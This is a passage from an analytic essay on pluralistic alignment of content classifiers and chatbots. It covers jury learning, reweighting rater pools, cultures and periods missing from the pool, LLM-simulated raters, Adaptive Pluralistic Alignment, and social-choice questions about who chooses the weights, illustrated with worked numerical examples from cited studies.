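Small groups are a problem because the software can seat only people who are in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues' test data had 54 Hispanic conservative men. If such a group had six seats on each jury, each man would sit on about one jury in nine, and the 100 juries would be much less varied than they appear. The interface blocks groups too small to fill their seats, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seats in the moderator study.

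Even a group with enough raters can lose influence if the model underestimates how much it differs from the majority. As the previous section explained, models tend to be less accurate for people who often disagree with others. If the model gave B raters an average of 0.70 instead of 1.00, the "harmful" share of the six-and-six jury would be 0.475 and the verdict would be "not harmful". Group B would have half of the seats, but some of its votes would be guesses based on group A's ratings.

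Allotting seats by trait can also lead the operator to treat one juror as speaking for a whole group. Gordon and colleagues tried to prevent this by modelling individuals and showing the range of opinion within each group. Xu and colleagues warn that models built around demographic patterns may capture a group's overall tendency rather than what its individual members think, especially for people who belong to several small groups.

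Allocating jury seats by attitude, such as strong support for free speech, might represent disagreement better than allocating them by age or race. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted raters' demographic traits from their survey answers. Toxicity predictions based on these guesses were about as good as those based on the real traits, which suggests that the traits added little to what the surveys already contained. As with reweighting, reallocating seats changes little when the groups' average ratings are close.

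An operator can also choose a jury to get the verdict it wants. With two groups, there are 13 possible juries, from no B raters to twelve. For the website's comment, four of them give the verdict "not harmful", eight give "harmful" and one is tied. The counterfactual tool calculates how many seats to move to change the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They recommend that organisations publish their jury's composition and let outsiders try other juries. It would also help to fix the composition before seeing verdicts on the disputed comments. Otherwise a platform could adjust the seats until it liked the result and then blame the jury. Gordon and colleagues list this evasion of responsibility among the method's risks.

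Composing a useful jury may require private information about the raters, such as their sexual orientation, and publishing the jury's composition and the jurors' votes makes the raters easier to identify.

Better prediction would not remove all of these problems. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which examines how organisations choose what their models predict, recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one assumes that the model's predictions are perfect and considers what concerns remain. For the website, a perfect model would correctly predict how all 1,000 raters would judge every comment. The operators would still not know whether the 200 B raters resemble the other B members, or whether half of the seats is the right share for group B.

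### Replications and later uses

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the jury-learning network with a newer language model and tested it on five datasets, including the original toxicity data. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse than the others on the toxicity data. Only 40% of the raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and the test data, compared with 85% or more in the other four. This is a plausible explanation because the network depends on recognising raters, but the experiment didn't test the effect of rater overlap separately. Xu and colleagues were also comparing the network with their own method, and reported that it needed extra tuning on this dataset. When they averaged the predictions for each comment, the methods performed similarly on the toxicity data.

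De and colleagues' *Supernotes* comes closest to testing whether people like what a simulated jury chooses. Users of the social network X can write notes that add context to misleading posts, but most posts with proposed notes never get one that enough users with different views rate as helpful. *Supernotes* used a language model to write 100 candidate notes for each post. A jury of modelled raters then scored them using X's formula, which rewards notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

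When the researchers used such juries to pick the best existing note on a post, the choice matched the real ratings 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate of guessing. They then showed people the winning new notes for 100 posts next to the best existing ones, and people preferred the new notes 75.2% of the time. Much of that advantage could come from the language model's writing, so a follow-up compared the winners with summaries by the same model that had not gone through the selection process. People rated the winners as more helpful 61.5% of the time. The selection process also checked for neutral wording, so the jury's own contribution may be smaller. The jurors were a random sample of X's raters, so the experiment did not test choosing seats by trait.

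*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a jury to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. Each juror is a personal reward model that ranks all the replies, and a voting rule picks the winner. The choice of rule matters more here than for a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose twelve jurors rank replies X, Y and Z as follows.

| Jurors | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | Z | Y |
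| 4 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |

If the reply with the most first places wins, that is X. Under instant-runoff voting, Z drops out because it has the fewest first places. Its three votes go to Y, which then beats X by seven to five. But Z would beat X by seven to five and Y by eight to four in head-to-head votes, so Z wins under a rule based on those votes.

Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because language models often produce near-identical replies, which could split their supporters' votes under a simpler rule. In Freedman's experiments, both the jury's composition and the voting rule could substantially change which reply won. The raters were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether the method represents real people well. Developers can also add jurors as opinions change.

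*Venire* uses a model to decide which cases need a panel, but leaves the voting to people. Koshy and colleagues built it for volunteer moderators on Reddit, who usually decide cases alone. The model predicts how each member of the team would rule and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. In a simulation with the toxicity data, sending a third of the comments to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset based on a real Reddit community's rule, 60% of the comments had to go to panels to achieve this. A wrong prediction wastes some of the moderators' time or leaves a contentious case to one person.

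## Cultures and periods missing from the pool

Suppose the website opens in a new country, and its members there form a third group, C. The operators want the classifier to reflect a target population that is 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, but nobody from C has ever rated a comment. Group C's weight would be its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool, which is 0.30/0 and therefore undefined. Weighting can make existing ratings count for more, but it can't supply the missing ratings from C.

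*PLURAL* (2026) is a dataset meant to help developers align AI with values around the world. It includes human evaluations from India, Brazil and Japan, but not from Malaysia or Zimbabwe, because the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants there.

### What the ratings still determine

The operators can at least calculate the lowest and highest values that the harmful share could take. In the ten existing ratings, 25% of A raters and 100% of B raters called the comment harmful. If nobody in C would agree with them, the combined share is

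$$0.35\times0.25+0.35\times1.00+0.30\times0=0.4375.$$

If everyone in C would agree, it is 0.7375. The range includes 0.5, so the ratings don't determine the verdict. Its width always equals the absent group's share of the target population, so more raters from A and B cannot narrow it. The range also treats the figures for A and B as exact, although B's comes from two people.

Any single estimate within the range depends on an assumption about C.

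| Assumption about C | Share of C who say "harmful" | Combined share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 0 | 0.44 | Not harmful |
| C resembles A | 0.25 | 0.51 | Harmful |
| C resembles the average of A and B | 0.625 | 0.625 | Harmful |
| C resembles B | 1.00 | 0.74 | Harmful |

The verdict changes when about 21% of C members object, so the comment stays up only if C members object less often than A members do. The operators may find that unlikely, but they can't rule it out from the ratings.

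Software often makes such an assumption without flagging it. If the operators drop C and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, they get 0.625, as in the third row. MRP estimates each country's effect from its ratings, so a country without ratings gets an effect of zero. The model then treats that country's people like average raters of the same age and education. A rater-level model predicts C's judgments from traits alone, and traits barely improved predictions for new raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments.

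Even a few real raters from C would help more than any of these assumptions. If the operators asked 20 randomly chosen C members, the standard error of C's share would be at most 0.11. Because C makes up 30% of the target, this adds an error of about 0.03 to the combined share. The combined share would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.07 on either side, instead of a range of 0.30.

### How far countries differ

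The assumptions the operators can reasonably make about C depend on how much opinions vary between countries. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each person rated 40 online comments on a five-point scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Every comment had at least three raters from each region.

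Average ratings by region ranged from 0.80, in both Oceania and the region that includes China, to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Differences between single countries were larger. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China, though the Chinese raters had an unusual age mix. Half of the participants had a written definition of "extremely offensive", which reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

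Ratings varied far more between people within a country than between countries. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed more concern than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher offensiveness ratings, but a country's average level of this concern had no significant effect. So although average ratings differ reliably between countries, a person's country is a weak predictor of how they will rate a comment.

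These figures suggest that C is unlikely to be at either extreme of the range for most comments. The gap of about 0.6 between the highest and lowest countries is 15% of the scale. If C's share were within 0.15 of the average for A and B, the combined share would be between 0.58 and 0.67, and the verdict would be "harmful". But the 0.6 gap is between averages over many comments. Countries can differ much more on a single comment, as A and B do here, by 0.75. The study also required fluent English, and fluent readers from different countries may be closer in outlook than their countries' populations are, so the true gaps may be larger.

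Preferences about chatbots vary within countries too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell on each side of both value scales in the survey. One or two raters could not represent C's views on such questions.

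Asking A and B raters what C members would think is a poor substitute for asking C members. In the human study in *Whose Norms?* (2026), people from several countries judged scenarios set in their own country and elsewhere, and they agreed least about their own. Outsiders may have a simpler picture of a country than the people who live there. If so, A and B raters could agree closely about C and still be wrong, as Democrats and Independents were about what Republicans would find offensive.

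Recruiting from C solves only part of the problem if the items leave out what C members want. *Cultivating Pluralism* collected sets of four replies to everyday requests from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that expressed traditional values, and only 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. A rater who prefers a traditional reply would usually have none to choose, and giving that rater's choices more weight would not reveal the preference. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

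### Filling the gap with simulated raters

A language model can produce ratings meant to represent C at almost no cost. The developer describes an imaginary person, such as a 40-year-old woman from C's country who has a degree, and asks the model to judge the comment as that person would.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the jury-learning network to compare it with their own method, DEM-MoE (Demographic-Aware Mixture of Experts). They also tested whether simulated ratings improve DEM-MoE, a network that contains several smaller networks, or experts. For each prediction, it picks two or three experts based on the text, the rater's identity and the rater's traits.

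The researchers first compared simulated ratings from four language models with real ones. On three of five datasets, the best model overall, Llama 3.3 70B, had a smaller error than always predicting the dataset's average rating. On the other two, polite emails and conversations between doctors and patients, none of the four models did better than predicting the average.

The researchers then trained DEM-MoE on mixtures of real and simulated ratings. The simulated ratings helped most with offensive comments and chatbot safety. They helped little with politeness and not at all with the medical conversations, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience. Simulated people chosen at random helped more than a set the researchers selected to represent contrasting views.

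The experiment tested groups with few raters, not groups with none, because every simulated person had a combination of traits that already existed in the data. One of the training methods gives a simulated rating more weight if simulated ratings match real ones from similar people, and if such people are rare in the dataset. For C, there would be no real ratings to compare, and because the formula divides by the group's share of the data, the operators would again be dividing by zero.

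### Which groups demographic prompts help

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether describing a person to a model makes its ratings more like those of that person's group. The study used 23 open-weight language models and about 43,000 human judgments of how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. For each text, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible answers with each group's actual answers. The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

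Without a demographic description, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, adding a description moved answers closer to those of White raters and men but further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. These declines in similarity were largest for offensive comments. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of its answers one step in the wrong direction. For Black women, the drop was 0.087.

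The next table shows how the instruction-tuned models changed their average offensiveness rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group described | Real difference from all raters' average | Change caused by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. The models also gave higher ratings when rating as women, although women rated like everyone else. The models' politeness ratings started too low, so raising them generally improved the models' scores, even when the increase was wrong for the group. For example, Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but models describing themselves as Asian rated them as more polite.

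Base models, which have not had instruction tuning, matched every group more closely when given a description. The researchers therefore suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect. The base models were less accurate to begin with, so switching to them is not an obvious solution. Larger models matched raters better overall but gained no more from descriptions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial systems might behave differently.

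Xu and colleagues, in contrast, found no general gap in accuracy between simulated ratings for large and small groups. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues measured the total error of ratings made with a description, while Occhipinti and colleagues measured what the description added. The second measurement is more relevant to C because the operators want to know whether naming C's country brings the answers closer to C's opinions.

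### Simulated people are too predictable

In real groups, some people hold views that their background would not suggest. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this variation language models preserve when they simulate people. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description contained 31 details, including country, age, education and the person's own answers about 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, and the researchers compared these answers with the respondents' own.

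The 31 details explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers varied less overall, which inflates the models' percentages, but even in absolute terms the details explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Repeating the questions did not restore the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for the same person, the variation among its answers was only 12% of the unexplained variation among real people.

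A thousand simulated C members would therefore not be worth a thousand real ones. They could still be useful for estimating an average. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical answer for someone with the same details. One real person's answer had a correlation of only 0.44, because individuals vary so much around what is typical. But averaging the answers of $n$ real people with the same details would raise the correlation to

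$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{0.19+0.81/n}},$$

which is about 0.57 for two people and 0.64 for three. On this measure, a simulation is worth between one and three real people, however many times the developer runs it.

A correlation also doesn't measure errors that shift every answer in the same direction. On a typical question, the models' averages were 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations away from the real averages. One in five real respondents had no interest in politics, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones. Suppose the operators simulate C and find that 30% would call the comment harmful, which gives a combined share of about 0.53. If the simulation's average were off by 0.44 standard deviations, the true combined share could be as low as 0.47 or as high as 0.59, and the operators still wouldn't know the verdict.

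Country accounted for 32% of the predictable part of people's answers, but only 14% of that part in Gemini's simulated answers and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's answers still varied more with country than people's did, because the descriptions influenced them much more overall, while GPT-5-mini's varied less. The models relied more on stated values that resembled the question. For instance, they based their answers about reducing income differences largely on how much the person valued equal treatment. Errors in the effect of country are a particular problem for a culture missing from the pool, because the developer has no local answers to correct them.

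*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated and real country averages in the same survey. With the language model Qwen, the two had a median correlation of 0.44 across 42 questions, so the model put countries partly in the right order. But its averages were typically off by 1.13 scale points, and the differences between countries were only 28% as large as in the real data. The combined share for the website depends on C's actual level, so a roughly correct ranking of countries is little help.

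Accuracy varies by country as well. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that language models match opinion best in Scandinavia and central Europe and worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The accuracy gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the gap between groups within any one demographic trait.

### The "Ghost Annotator"

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for the raters a model most resembles when it makes a "ghost prediction", meaning a label that no human rater chose. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of harmful content. They calculated how unexpected each rater's answers were, given the model's predictions, and summarised each rater with three numbers. They then summarised the model in the same way, using only its ghost predictions, and called the result the Ghost Annotator.

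Lai and colleagues compared groups using the ratings that Davani and colleagues had collected. They selected the quarter of raters most similar to each Ghost Annotator and calculated what percentage of each group's members were in that quarter. If group made no difference, the figure would be about 25% for every group. When they built the Ghost Annotator from any of the other three datasets, the figure was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, the lowest of ten groups, and about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the highest. All four models gave nearly the same figures.

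Lai and colleagues suggest that the models share a bias from their training text. That is possible, but four models producing almost identical numbers on three different tasks would be surprising. The uniformity could instead come from reducing every rater and model to three numbers. When the researchers built the Ghost Annotator from Davani and colleagues' own dataset, the pattern disappeared. The figure for the young African men was 27% with one Llama model and 13% with another.

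The young African men were also the largest of the ten groups, and the paper concludes from this that recruiting more raters is not enough to align a model with a group. The experiment can't support this conclusion because the researchers prompted the models and did not train them on these ratings, so the number of raters in a group couldn't affect the predictions.

Together, these studies support only limited use of simulated raters. Suchecki and Florès consider them suitable for testing questionnaires and exploring broad patterns. The website could use simulations to find comments on which C's opinion might change the verdict, then ask real C members about those comments. It would also need real answers to check the simulations' accuracy.

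### Missing periods

A rater pool can lack people from other periods as well as other cultures, and developers can't recruit people from the past or future. Old surveys and texts show some of what earlier generations thought, but those people were responding to different questions and material from those given to raters. Developers can only make assumptions about future opinion.

A population's opinion can change because its members change their minds, or because people with different opinions replace those who die or leave. If a share $r$ of the population is replaced between two surveys, the total change is

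$$(1-r)\,d+r\,(e-l),$$

where $d$ is the change among those who stay, $e$ is the share of newcomers who hold the opinion, and $l$ is the share of leavers who held it.

In the New Zealand survey on blasphemy, the share of people who found the phrase totally unacceptable rose from 46% in 2021 to 53% in 2025. If 2% of adults were replaced each year, $r$ in the formula would be 0.08. Replacement alone could then explain the 7-point rise only if nearly all the newcomers objected to the phrase and hardly any of the leavers had. If newcomers were 20 points more likely to object than leavers, replacement would add 1.6 points, and objection among those who stayed would have had to rise by about 6 points. Apart from sampling error, most of the rise must therefore come from people who changed their minds.

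The reason a group's opinions changed determines which old ratings a developer can keep. If its membership changed, ratings from people who are still members remain valid, and the developer needs to add ratings from newcomers and remove those from people who left. Weighting today's raters to a future age mix might then give a reasonable forecast, if young people keep their opinions as they age. If members changed their minds, their earlier ratings are out of date, and giving more weight to the young would not correct them. Asking the same people the same questions again would show which change is happening.

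### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman proposes a way to keep a model up to date without retraining it from scratch. To show the risk of not updating it, she imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence had built AI, aligned it to the values of their time and put it into wide use. It would now be holding society to values that most people have abandoned.

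Her method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, starts with a low-rank reward model such as LoRe. The developer needs a large dataset to learn the shared scoring functions, but only does this once. Juries of modelled people then vote on the language model's candidate answers, as the previous section described.

After some time, the developer recruits new people and asks them a few of the original questions. The scoring functions stay fixed, and a simple regression estimates each newcomer's weights. The newcomers then join the jury pool. With six scoring functions, each new juror adds only six weights, so regular updates take little work.

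No one can yet test the method on future opinions, so Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each of the six scoring functions corresponded to a moral concern from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority or purity. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 5 rated each candidate answer from −2 to 2 on how strongly it opposed or supported each concern.

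Freedman set the simulated people's values by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century population were traditionalists, with high weights on authority and purity and a negative weight on equality. The 20th-century population was half traditionalist and half liberal, and the 21st-century population was 70% progressive and 30% conservative. The regression estimated each person's weights from their answers to 20 comparisons. The estimated weights put pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time.

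Juries of 30 then voted on women's rights, marriage and the punishment of witches. When asked whether women should have the same rights as men, the 16th-century jury chose an answer that said no, citing divine order. The 20th-century jury chose one that supported votes for women who had earned them through war work, and the 21st-century jury chose one that supported equal rights without conditions. A jury with ten members from each century chose the refusal under two voting rules and the war-work answer under two others.

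Freedman acknowledges that most of the differences between centuries follow "by construction" from the values she chose. The simulation shows that the procedure can recover weights and turn them into different decisions, but it provides no evidence about whether the method would have followed real moral change.

The vote on witches shows how far the simulated people can be from real ones. The 20th-century jury most often chose an answer calling it the "plain duty" of the state to punish witchcraft. The scores explain why. For a typical 20th-century traditionalist, that answer's score is

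$$0.8(1)+0.8(1)+0.8(1)+0.8(1.5)+0.6(2)=4.8,$$

with terms for care, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. An answer saying that the accused were innocent and had suffered under torture scores −0.1. Real traditionalists in the 20th century could value authority and purity and still oppose witch trials because they didn't believe in witches. None of the six functions represents what people believe to be true.

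### How far a jury can fall behind

Freedman also calculates how well a jury could follow a population whose values keep changing. In her sliding-window version, the developer recruits $N$ people in each period and keeps only those from the last $\omega$ periods. Each person is a direction in the space of the scoring functions, because multiplying all of someone's weights by the same positive number does not change how that person ranks the answers. The distance between two people is 0 if their directions are the same and 2 if they are opposite. The distance between a jury and the population, $W_1$, is the average distance that people would have to move to turn one into the other. It satisfies

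$$W_1(\text{jury},\text{population})\le \text{estimation}+\text{sampling}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the population can move in one period.

- Estimation error is the average distance between the jurors' true directions and those that the regression estimated from their answers.
- Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors cannot perfectly match the population from which the developer drew them.
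- Staleness, the last term, arises because some jurors joined several periods ago.

With $\omega=5$ and $\delta=0.02$, the newest jurors are up to date and the older ones are at most 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 behind. The average is at most (5 − 1) × 0.02/2 = 0.04, an angle of about 2 degrees.

Shortening the window to one period would remove staleness but cut the jury to a fifth of its size. At the rate Freedman expects with six scoring functions, a jury five times as large has only about a quarter less sampling error, and halving the error takes at least 32 times as many jurors. The longer window is therefore worthwhile if the sampling error is large or values change slowly.

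The bound requires the developer to know $\delta$ in advance, but sudden events can change opinions faster than they changed before. It also requires each period's recruits to be a random sample of the population. If the website never recruits from C, regular updates will keep the jury close to current opinion in A and B but will still leave out C.

### Values outside the fixed functions

The bound measures the distance between the jury and the population only on what the scoring functions cover. If people develop a concern that none of these functions measures, the jury can be far from the population even when all three terms of the bound are small.

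Suppose the website learned two scoring functions, one for politeness and one for factual accuracy. Some years later, members start to object to comments that reveal where someone lives. If two comments are equally polite and accurate but one contains a home address, every possible juror gives them the same score, because a juror's score is a weighted sum of politeness and accuracy. Recruiting more jurors or changing their weights would not help.

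The developer might not notice, because the new recruits answer questions from the original dataset. If those questions contain no home addresses, the old scoring functions will fit the recruits' answers well. To detect the problem, the developer has to include recent material and check whether the model predicts new recruits' choices as accurately as it predicted earlier choices. If accuracy has fallen, the developer may need to learn new scoring functions from a large dataset, which the method was meant to avoid.

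The candidate answers can impose a similar limit. A jury can only choose among the answers the language model writes, so it cannot choose the answer that people with new values would prefer unless the model is able to produce it.

### Following opinion and correcting it

A jury that perfectly matches present opinion also reproduces the mistakes in that opinion. In the simulation, the 16th-century jury voted to punish witches, and better estimates of its members' values would have made that verdict more certain. Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment responds to moral change only after people's preferences have changed.

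According to Freedman, an earlier, more ambitious project, *ProgressGym* (2024), tries to model the process that produces moral change and extrapolate where it will lead, a task called "progress alignment". A system that could do this might avoid some errors before most people recognised them.

Extrapolation can fail even for a single opinion over a few years. If the 2013–2021 trend in the New Zealand survey had continued, 37% of people would have found the blasphemous phrase totally unacceptable in 2025, but 53% did.

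Even a more accurate forecast would not show which opinion is better. A model can learn from history that attitudes to blasphemy softened and then partly hardened again, but the survey figures don't show which change was an improvement. Someone would have to decide that before using this history as a guide to moral progress.

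## Whether correction removes bias or moves the choice of weights

The website's uncorrected rater pool gives group B 20% of the influence over a verdict, and reweighting to match the membership raises this to 50%. A sceptic could object that both figures are weights. Recruitment produced the 20% without anyone choosing it, and the operators chose the 50%. Jury seats are weights too, and an error model weights raters by their estimated accuracy. On this view, correcting a rater pool only moves the choice of weights from whoever recruited the raters to whoever adjusts the numbers afterwards, without removing any bias.

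The sceptic is right that every combined rating has weights. Whether a correction can still remove bias depends on what "bias" means.

### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean error relative to a stated target. If the operators want to know what share of their members would call the comment harmful, 0.40 and 0.625 are two estimates of the same number, and one is closer. Counting group B at 20% is then a factual mistake about the membership rather than a difference of values. A random sample of members can reveal the error, and better recruitment can reduce it.

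Bias can also mean that the target itself is wrong. A critic might think the people the comment attacks should decide the verdict. This critic could accept every rating and estimate and still reject the result. More ratings won't settle the dispute, because they record what people think of the comment, not whose opinion should count.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that any claim to represent people's preferences must state "whose preferences define success". Their formula for a population's answers is the same weighted average that poststratification uses. Someone must specify the population before data can supply each group's answers and its share of that population.

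The target also determines which errors a developer will notice. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, but a model predicts the reverse. The model is badly wrong about both groups, but its overall figure of 50% is correct, so a developer whose stated target is the overall figure would find no bias.

### The break-even share

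Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of each group that call a comment harmful, and let $w$ be group B's share of the total weight. The combined share is $(1-w)s_A+w\,s_B$. It equals the threshold $t$ when

$$w^*=\frac{t-s_A}{s_B-s_A}=\frac{0.50-0.25}{1.00-0.25}=\frac13.$$

The break-even share for group B is one third of the weight. The verdict on the website's comment is "harmful" whenever B holds more than that, so the operators only have to defend giving B more than a third, not exactly 50%.

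Several targets are plausible, and they fall on both sides of that line. The population shares in the table are invented.

| Target | Group B's share | Combined share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the site's home country | 0.30 | 0.475 | Not harmful |
| Members of the site | 0.50 | 0.625 | Harmful |
| People the comment attacks | 0.90 | 0.925 | Harmful |
| Everyone alive | 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.96 | Undetermined |

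Each target has something in its favour. Residents live under the laws that apply to the site, members have to read what it publishes, and the people under attack bear most of the harm. The last row assumes that group A also makes up 5% of humanity and that the other 90% belong to groups that have never rated a comment, so the existing ratings provide almost no evidence about the answer. The table also assumes that B residents who don't use the site think like B members, which the operators would have to check.

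The break-even share here is an estimate based on very few people. If one of the two B raters had answered differently, $s_B$ would be 0.50 and the break-even share would be 1, so no weighting could produce a "harmful" majority. If 60% of all B members object, the break-even share is 0.71. The members' verdict would then be "not harmful", and only the third target would still give "harmful". Better data can change which targets conflict, but it can't determine which target to use.

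### When the weights matter

A weighted average lies between the lowest and the highest group share, so if every group has the same majority verdict, no choice of weights can change the result. The next table adds five invented comments to the website's original one.

| Comment | Group A | Group B | Verdict with B at 20% | Verdict with B at 50% | Break-even share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
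| Threat of violence | 0.90 | 0.95 | Harmful | Harmful | None |
| Recipe | 0.02 | 0.05 | Not harmful | Not harmful | None |
| Original comment | 0.25 | 1.00 | Not harmful | Harmful | 0.33 |
| Mild swearing | 0.45 | 0.60 | Not harmful | Harmful | 0.33 |
| Joke about A's religion | 0.70 | 0.20 | Harmful | Not harmful | 0.40 |
| Political insult | 0.10 | 0.70 | Not harmful | Not harmful | 0.67 |

Two weightings produce different verdicts only if the break-even share lies between them. The groups disagree about the political insult, but its break-even share is above 50%, so weights of 20% and 50% produce the same verdict. The swearing comment has the same break-even share as the original comment, though the gap between the groups is only a fifth as large. Even a small disagreement can make the verdict depend on the weights when opinion is close to the threshold.

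Weights affect more comments if a classifier is trained on the shares instead of the verdicts. Raising group B's weight from 20% to 50% changes the training target by 0.3 times the gap between the two groups' shares. The change is 0.225 for the original comment but only 0.015 for the threat.

The juries that moderators composed for Gordon and colleagues fit this pattern, since the verdicts they reversed tended to be on more divisive comments.

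### Three views of who should choose

Gordon and colleagues argue that since someone's views will prevail anyway, an explicit choice is better than a hidden one. They describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, which concerns the fairness of the process rather than the outcome. They compare objections to a jury's composition to a Batson challenge, in which one side in an American court case objects that the other has removed jurors on impermissible grounds. A critic of the website can attack a published rule that gives B two of twelve seats much more easily than an undisclosed 80:20 split.

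Gordon and colleagues accept that an explicit choice can still be a bad one. They also leave open who operates the jury tool and which comments go to a jury. Publishing a jury's composition makes the operators easier to criticise, but it changes nothing unless critics can make them respond.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical of the whole approach. Designers who want an AI system to follow society's views must make three ethical decisions before they consult anyone:

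- Standing is the question of whose views count. For the website, it includes whether people who are not members have a say when comments attack them. For AI in general, Baum also considers children, future generations, animals and AI systems.
- Measurement is the question of how to find out what those people think. Baum cites a review of 41 studies on how heavily people discount the future. Their estimates ranged from −6%, which values future gains above present ones, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Much of this variation seems to come from the methods.
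- Aggregation is the question of how to combine the views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who messaged it, so a vocal minority who messaged it repeatedly taught it to be vulgar.

Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because they have to decide how it should do so. He adds that this weakens the case for following public opinion and strengthens the case for building in a chosen ethical view. The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The second needs more support, because the two approaches leave designers with very different amounts of control. If the operators set B's weight at 50%, the members' opinions still determine the verdict on thousands of comments that the operators have never seen. Baum acknowledges that consulting society can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

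Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, are more hopeful. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A developer could select raters the way organisers select members of citizens' assemblies, or let the affected people elect representatives or delegate their votes to others.

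Anonymity, a standard condition in this field, requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots, which rules out giving some voters more weight than others. Reweighting the website's raters gives its members equal influence. One B rater counts as much as four A raters, which appears to break the rule, but each B rater also stands for four times as many members. Doubling the weight of people whom a comment attacks makes members' influence unequal, so it needs a separate justification, perhaps that those people have more at stake.

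Philosophers disagree about whether people with a larger stake in a decision should get a larger vote. Angell and Huseby (2020) note in *The All Affected Principle* that this question has received little attention, even from people who think everyone affected by a decision should have a say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that if people's right to take part comes from their interests, it is not obvious that everyone should have an equal right.

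Social choice theory can rule out some methods, but it doesn't identify a single best one. Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn people's rankings into a collective ranking while satisfying a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Even after agreeing on equal weights, a developer would still have to choose a voting rule, which can change the winner, as it did for the twelve jurors who ranked replies X, Y and Z.

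### Choosing the choosers

Political theorists face the same problem when they ask who should make up a democracy. In 2007 Robert Goodin named it "the problem of constituting the demos", where the demos is the group entitled to decide. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm. Only city residents could vote, although many people argued that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. The same question arises for the website about people who are discussed in its comments but are not members.

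The operators might try to avoid choosing the weights themselves by letting people vote on them. Suppose everyone in group A wants to give group B 20% of the weight, and everyone in B wants 50%. If the operators count the votes with the pool's 80:20 weights, A's proposal wins. If they weight the groups equally, the vote is a tie. The operators therefore need weights for this vote too, and holding another vote to choose those would require yet more weights, without end. According to this regress objection, any weighting must start from an arbitrary choice.

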